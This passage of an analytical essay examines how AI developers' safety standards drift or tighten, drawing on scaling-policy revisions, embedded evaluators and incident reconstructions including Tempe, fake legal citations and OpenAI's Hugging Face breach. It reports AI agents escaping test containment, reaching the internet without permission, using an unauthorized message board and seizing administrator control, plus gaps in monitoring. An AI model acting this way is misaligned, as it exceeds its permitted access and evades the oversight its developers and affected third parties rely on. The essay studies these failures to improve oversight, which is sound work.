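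Anthropic could be right that pausing alone would leave the world less safe. But any developer can make this argument at any time, and a company that fully accepts it will never pause alone, whatever its tests show. OpenAI's clause has the weakness Anthropic describes, because a company that may lower its requirements toward those of a careless rival lets that rival set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word.

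Under the proposed test, Anthropic's decision counts as normalization, but it does not look much like what Vaughan found at NASA. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* shows that the pause commitment survived versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Anthropic then dropped it in one large step after 29 months and publicly explained why. NASA's engineers hardly noticed that their standard had moved, whereas Anthropic's managers knew which standard they were giving up. Their decision was deliberate, although competitive pressure seems to have shaped it. Small steps are more likely to be found in versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which Anthropic issued within eight weeks in April and May 2026, with public marked-up copies.

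### The tightening of late 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. Its framework requires extra safeguards during development at that level, so the company slowed its work on the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had adopted this version of the rule 16 months earlier, before it knew what it would have to give up to follow it.

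OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, adding roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI cited two reasons, the Astra results and the July incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face specifically, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

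The September pause followed more directly from an incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors had detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and released a later version in November.

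Across the series, companies cited rivals when they loosened commitments and mainly cited bad news about their models when they tightened safeguards. Dates alone would be weak evidence for this pattern. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, writes that reports of agents acting outside their instructions have appeared every week or two since late August. If such reports arrive at random, once every ten days on average, there is a 95 percent chance (1 − e^(−3)) that a randomly chosen date falls within 30 days after one. For rival releases arriving at random once a month on average, the chance is 63 percent. Almost any policy change that autumn would therefore have followed an incident within 30 days, and most would have followed a competitor's release as well.

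The content of the changes is better evidence. After models reached the internet during research, OpenAI now trains them without live internet access and has teams of models test the barriers. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures that the company's existing tests had missed and the new tests the company built from those failures. These measures address faults the company had found, as one would expect if it were learning.

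OpenAI is also changing who bears the burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar, but they want the people who can halt a model to be independent of those who want to ship it. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders can reject an internal advisory group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

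The tightening does not rule out drift over a longer period. A few months of strict practice after a frightening summer could reflect learning, or could be the start of a cycle like the one at drug companies, whose extra caution faded.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Documents mainly record what a company decides to write down. OpenAI disclosed in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from its framework. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the July incident because it arose much earlier in development.

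In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, office space, company laptops and access to roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

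OpenAI's arrangement is more limited, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics object that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

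Altman made his promise after Anthropic made a similar one, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A rival's move can therefore lead a company to tighten its safeguards, so Barkett and colleagues' test needs to record whether each change tightens or loosens safeguards, as well as what prompted it.

How long evaluators stay at a company strongly affects whether they can detect drift. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. A team can find a missing safeguard in six weeks, but it can't observe a standard slipping over two years. A team that stays for years can, but it may come to share its host's view of risk. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is already too close.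 METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Companies could reduce the problem by rotating evaluators and having each team repeat some of its predecessors' measurements.

### What staff can see, and who speaks

Employees can see unreleased models, failed tests and reviews that managers cut short to meet a deadline. Several have spoken publicly after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, left the following month, saying the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. William Saunders, another former employee, testified before a Senate subcommittee that September. The closest thing to direct testimony of normalization comes from several such accounts,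 which Barkett and colleagues say describe standards eroding through a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. They were worried about the speed of the whole industry, so the letter provides little evidence about whether any one company's standards had slipped.

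*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that the models were hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down even when doing so is costly.

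These accounts do not all support drift. Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An executive who did this while understanding the danger would be closer to the "amoral calculator" that Vaughan considered and rejected as an explanation for NASA's conduct. Other sources thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which fits structural secrecy better. Normalization should make the people closest to the work less worried, so widespread alarm among researchers suggests that they, at least, have not come to see the risk as normal.

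The number of employees who speak out is a poor measure of how many share their concerns. At a company of 5,000, a reporter could find about 25 sources if 100 employees are worried and a quarter of them talk, or if 3,000 are worried and just under 1 percent talk. People who leave in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and reporters look for people with something alarming to tell, but employees who own shares or fear for their jobs have reasons to keep quiet. Selection can therefore make concern look more or less common than it is.

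It matters less for specific claims that someone can check. For instance, the report that models are hard to contain agrees with OpenAI's account of the September escape. To measure opinion, an outside group could confidentially ask all technical staff the same questions every few months, including whether they had seen anyone waive a safety requirement and whether they would have accepted that a year earlier.

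### Whether knowing about drift prevents it

AI developers know far more about organizational failure than NASA did in 1986. They employ safety teams, and several publish warnings about their own technology. Barkett and colleagues count this as a limit on their analogy, but argue that awareness is not enough if the pressures remain. NASA's history supports them. Vaughan's book on Challenger came out in 1996. Seven years later, NASA lost Columbia after treating foam strikes much as it had treated O-ring damage, though it is unclear how many of the managers involved had read the book.

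A company that understands the risk perfectly may still bear too little of the loss to act on it, like the claims department that saved money by skipping checks. Suppose a pause would cost the company $2 billion and lower the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by half a percentage point. The pause is worth $5 billion to the world, but only $1 billion to a company that can lose at most $200 billion. If a rule made its rivals pause too, and this cut the cost to $500 million, the company would gain by pausing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked for common rules partly for this reason, and that it described its own pause as harmful to its competitive position.

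Awareness seems to help most when a company turns it into a rule or a tool before the pressure comes. OpenAI's written threshold gave it a reason to slow work on Astra, and its monitors caught the September escape. Such measures can still erode. In a year without a serious incident, monitoring that adds 20 percent to the computing bill would be an obvious target for managers under pressure to cut costs, because it would seem to be finding nothing.

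## Incident reports: why relying on AI made sense to the people involved

After an accident, investigators can often obtain evidence that a company would never publish in a policy document, such as video from inside a car or a log of security alerts. This evidence lets them apply the principle of local rationality to particular decisions, including decisions to rely on AI.

### How to reconstruct a decision

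Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, warns investigators against becoming a "retrospective outsider", who looks back on events that seem to lead inevitably to an accident and points out where people went wrong. His *Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2017) tells them to find out instead how people's actions made sense in the circumstances. An investigator can do this in six steps:

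1. Fix the moment of the decision as exactly as the records allow.
2. List what the person knew then, and list separately what colleagues knew but had not passed on.
3. Identify the goals that competed, such as speed, cost and safety.
4. Estimate what it would have cost to check.
5. Find out what earlier results had suggested.
6. Remove everything that anyone learned later.

Interviews help with the second step. Roe (2024), in *Local rationality questions*, suggests asking people how they would have described the situation to a colleague at the time, and how heavy their workload was. People may misremember or protect themselves, so investigators need to compare the answers with other records. Investigators can use the finished reconstruction to explain a decision without approving of it.

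### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as its designers intended. They relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over, but she was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds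 before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Several earlier choices had left this one person as the last protection. Volvo had built the car with a system that warned the driver of a collision and braked automatically, but it switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. That was a good reason not to run them together as they were, but it did not justify leaving a gap in protection. Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced.

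Engineers added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision, and other vehicles had already hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times in about 18 months. The engineers assumed an attentive person would handle any real emergency, but the car didn't warn that person when the delay began.

Uber removed the second operator from its test cars in September and October 2017, a decision that shows how the six steps work. Until then, one person had watched the road from the driver's seat while another noted unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet let the driver record an event with one or two touches. Uber also wanted more test cars on the road, and having one operator per car made that possible. Past results were reassuring, since in most of the recorded crashes another vehicle had hit the test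 car.

Giving the second person's job to the driver made sense if the job was only a list of tasks, because the tablet had made those tasks easy enough for the driver to do. But the second person could also spot hazards, and their presence could remind the driver to pay attention. A manager who thought of the role as note-taking could easily overlook these benefits. The driver also now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

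The cars already had cameras pointed at the operators, so it would have been easy to check how they behaved alone. Supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. On her last trip, the operator was looking down toward the bottom of the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. If a supervisor had checked ten random moments of driving from such a trip, the chance of finding her looking up in all ten would have been less than 2 percent (0.66^10).

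The operator's experience probably made the risk seem small. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been reprimanded and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. On the first loop that evening, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road, and nothing happened. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was using the tablet just before the crash, but video, streaming records and data from the tablet contradicted her.

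The company's experience was weak evidence too. By the time of the crash, its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. US driving at the time resulted in a little over one death per 100 million miles. A car 100 times as deadly would have had about an even chance of covering the company's distance without a death.

### What the choices did together

Suppose the software fails to respond to a pedestrian. The chance of a collision is then roughly

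P = a · b · v

where a is the chance that the driver misses the danger, b the chance that a second operator misses it too, and v the chance that Volvo's system fails to prevent the collision. Let a be 5 percent, b 50 percent and v 20 percent, all invented figures. With all three protections, P is 0.5 percent. Switching off Volvo's system raises it to 2.5 percent, and removing the second operator as well raises it to 5 percent. But if a driver who is alone looks down 34 percent of the time, and misses the danger whenever that happens, P is at least 34 percent. The risk is then 68 times what it was at first.

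An engineer who worked only on the radar conflict would have seen a fivefold increase at most, and might have thought two attentive people could make up for it. A manager who worked only on staffing would have seen a doubling. The largest increase came from the effect of one choice on another person's behavior, which neither would have found by examining only their own area. This is closer to the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which separate decisions combined badly, than to a long series of small steps. Removing one of two operators was a large change, and Uber made it within two months.

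Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system would control the brakes. Under the sixth step, an investigator must leave these facts out of the reconstruction, but can still use them to ask whether anyone at Uber had requested the same changes earlier.

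### Court filings with invented citations

Court decisions document many more incidents, but in less detail. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI model invented, usually a citation to a nonexistent case. The database listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026).

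The total has tripled in less than ten months, but the list grew by about five decisions a day both before and after May. If people were using AI for more filings over that period, the share with invented citations may have fallen. Judges may also have stopped writing about every case they notice.

Many of the people involved are not lawyers. Of 50 decisions listed from late April and early May 2026, 28 concerned people who represented themselves, 18 concerned lawyers, and the rest included judges and an arbitrator.

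404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects explanations from court records. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief, asked a paralegal to draft it and did not have time to review the draft carefully. A lawyer in Hawaii relied on a temporary attorney whom the lawyer had "previously worked with and trusted", and one in Arizona pointed to a brief writer's "prior performance". A lawyer in Louisiana checked the citations with a research tool that itself used AI. These accounts fit local rationality well, but the lawyers were writing to judges who could punish them, which gave them a strong motive to appear busy and misled.

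One Washington lawyer wrote of an AI research tool, "I have never had a problem or issue using this tool", and admitted ignoring the supplier's warning to check citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented material in 17 to 33 percent of such tools' answers. At 17 percent, a lawyer who asked 20 questions would have only about a 2 percent chance of receiving no invented material. Unless the tool had improved a great deal, the Washington lawyer may have seen no problems only because nobody had been looking for errors.

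### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report published the same day describe several decisions staff had made beforehand.

OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full ability to attack software, and safeguards that make a model refuse would have distorted the results. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can alert staff without changing a model's score. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not this test. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

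Staff also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorized message board and agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The report does not explain this advice, but we can see why it seemed sensible. The test was supposed to involve attacks, so staff would have expected it to set off alarms and taken the alert as evidence that it was working. They also apparently knew of no harm outside the company, and stopping the test would have meant losing results.

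The agents' heavy activity then knocked out an internal software service on 4 July, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and closed the known weaknesses. This is a normal way to handle a software flaw, but it assumes that the flaw is the main problem. Closing one flaw gains little time if the main problem is that agents keep looking for more. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

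The leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although other staff had seen them in May and June. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy. An investigator should therefore not assume that everyone at OpenAI knew what some staff knew.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how to judge these people. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have". OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts, so responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

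### Negligence, gambling and complacency

Local rationality has three main rivals. Negligence means failing to take care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. A deliberate gambler understands the danger and accepts it for some gain. A complacent person stops paying enough attention because the system seldom fails. Each leaves different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence to look for | Tempe | Court filings | OpenAI |
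|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A cheap, known precaution that people skipped | Supervisors rarely watched the video | Lawyers did not look up the cases | Existing monitors did not cover the test |
| Gambling | Signs that people understood the danger | A manager's warning days before the crash | A lawyer ignored the supplier's warning | Early alerts, but no sign that staff expected a breach elsewhere |
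| Complacency | Less attention after good results | Long looks away from the road | "Never had a problem" | Little direct evidence |

The NTSB favored complacency as an explanation for the Tempe operator's behavior. It cited research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and get worse as failures become rarer. This explains why she might have felt safe, but it doesn't fully explain what she did. The show was already streaming when the car reached a public road, so she had made a choice that company policy prohibited rather than simply losing concentration partway through the drive.

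For lawyers, negligence is usually the best explanation. They have a long-standing duty to make sure their filings are accurate, and looking up a cited case takes minutes. Some may instead be gambling that an invented case won't be noticed. Suppose checking a brief takes $300 of a lawyer's time, one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, and a court notices half of these and imposes a $2,500 fine. The expected fine is $125, so a lawyer who ignored reputation and the client's interests would save money by not checking. But an investigator would need evidence that the lawyer had thought about the risk to establish that it was a gamble.

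Different explanations can also apply to different people in the same accident. In the Uber crash, the engineers had a sound technical reason to separate the braking systems, the operator seems to have become complacent, and managers neglected an easy check. An investigator who looked for a single explanation of the crash would be wrong about at least one of them.

### Whether local rationality excuses everything

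One objection to local rationality is that nearly every action, including many crimes, made some sense to the person who took it. Some supporters invite this objection by overstating the principle. Psych Safety's *Local Rationality*, for example, rejects the idea that an investigator could uncover a right answer that the people involved had missed. If no investigator could do that, none could ever conclude that someone had decided badly. Investigators can help keep the principle useful by asking whether competent peers with the same information would have done the same, and whether the person set aside a clear warning.

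Uber's decision about Volvo's brakes does fairly well on the first question, because Volvo agreed that the systems could not run together. Phone use also extended beyond one operator. Uber seldom checked, yet it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Its rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

Those 18 cases were also a warning that operators were not watching the road. Another warning came on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, when the manager Robbie Miller emailed the head of the self-driving unit and other executives and lawyers. He wrote that some drivers had not been properly vetted or trained (BBC, *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*). He also wrote that a car was "damaged nearly every other day" in February (Fortune, 2018), and he proposed putting a second person back in each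 vehicle (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February alone, but the NTSB counted 37 over about 18 months. The NTSB's figure covers only cars in autonomous mode, which may explain the gap. The email was written after the autumn 2017 decision, so it is evidence only against the later decision to keep testing with one operator after 13 March. Even then, five days is a short time for a large company to respond.

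Lawyers do worst on both questions. Fortune (2025) calls cases with invented citations outliers in lawyers' use of AI, so most lawyers who use it apparently avoid them. Warnings have been public since 2023. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. A law librarian quoted in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) was surprised that lawyers still do this "when it's been in the news". People who represent themselves have a better excuse, since they may not have seen these warnings.

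Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, models went beyond the permitted scope in 19 cases. According to OpenAI, two involved one of its models and the rest involved another developer's. Developers therefore seem to have shared the assumption that their test environments would contain the models. But this does not show that others would have restarted tests three days after their agents caused an outage. By then OpenAI had strong warnings, and it could have extended its existing monitoring before it restarted.

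Asking whether competent peers would have made the same choice can show that punishing one person would be unfair or useless, but not that the practice is safe. If a whole profession has drifted, those peers will make the same choice, and the answer will be reassuring even though the practice is dangerous.

### Decisions that ended well

Incident reports are written after harm occurs, so they leave out most of the decisions an investigator would need for comparison. The NTSB measured where one operator looked on one trip. If other operators also looked down a third of the time on uneventful trips, she was following normal practice. If they looked down 2 percent of the time, she was unusual and the case for drift is weaker. Footage from the other cars could have shown how often other operators looked down.

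The court database also doesn't record how many filings were written with AI. Its 1,492 US cases would be about 3 percent of 50,000 such filings, but about 0.15 percent of a million. Many invented citations also go unnoticed, and a court may correct others without writing a decision. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a British list has reached 100 cases, but only by including suspected ones.

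OpenAI's reports likewise omit how many earlier alerts staff had correctly ignored. Their advice on 27 June looks like routine judgment that failed once if they had already dismissed 500 harmless alerts, but much worse if this was the first alert of its kind. The outside review was narrower still. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the May observations, the advice of 27 June and the outage, which matter most for deciding whether staff had come to treat such behavior as normal.

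Organizations could collect the missing cases with little effort. A court could choose 500 filings at random each year and look up every citation. An AI developer could record each time staff let a test continue after an alert, along with their reasons. Someone else could then review a sample of these decisions before knowing how the tests turned out.
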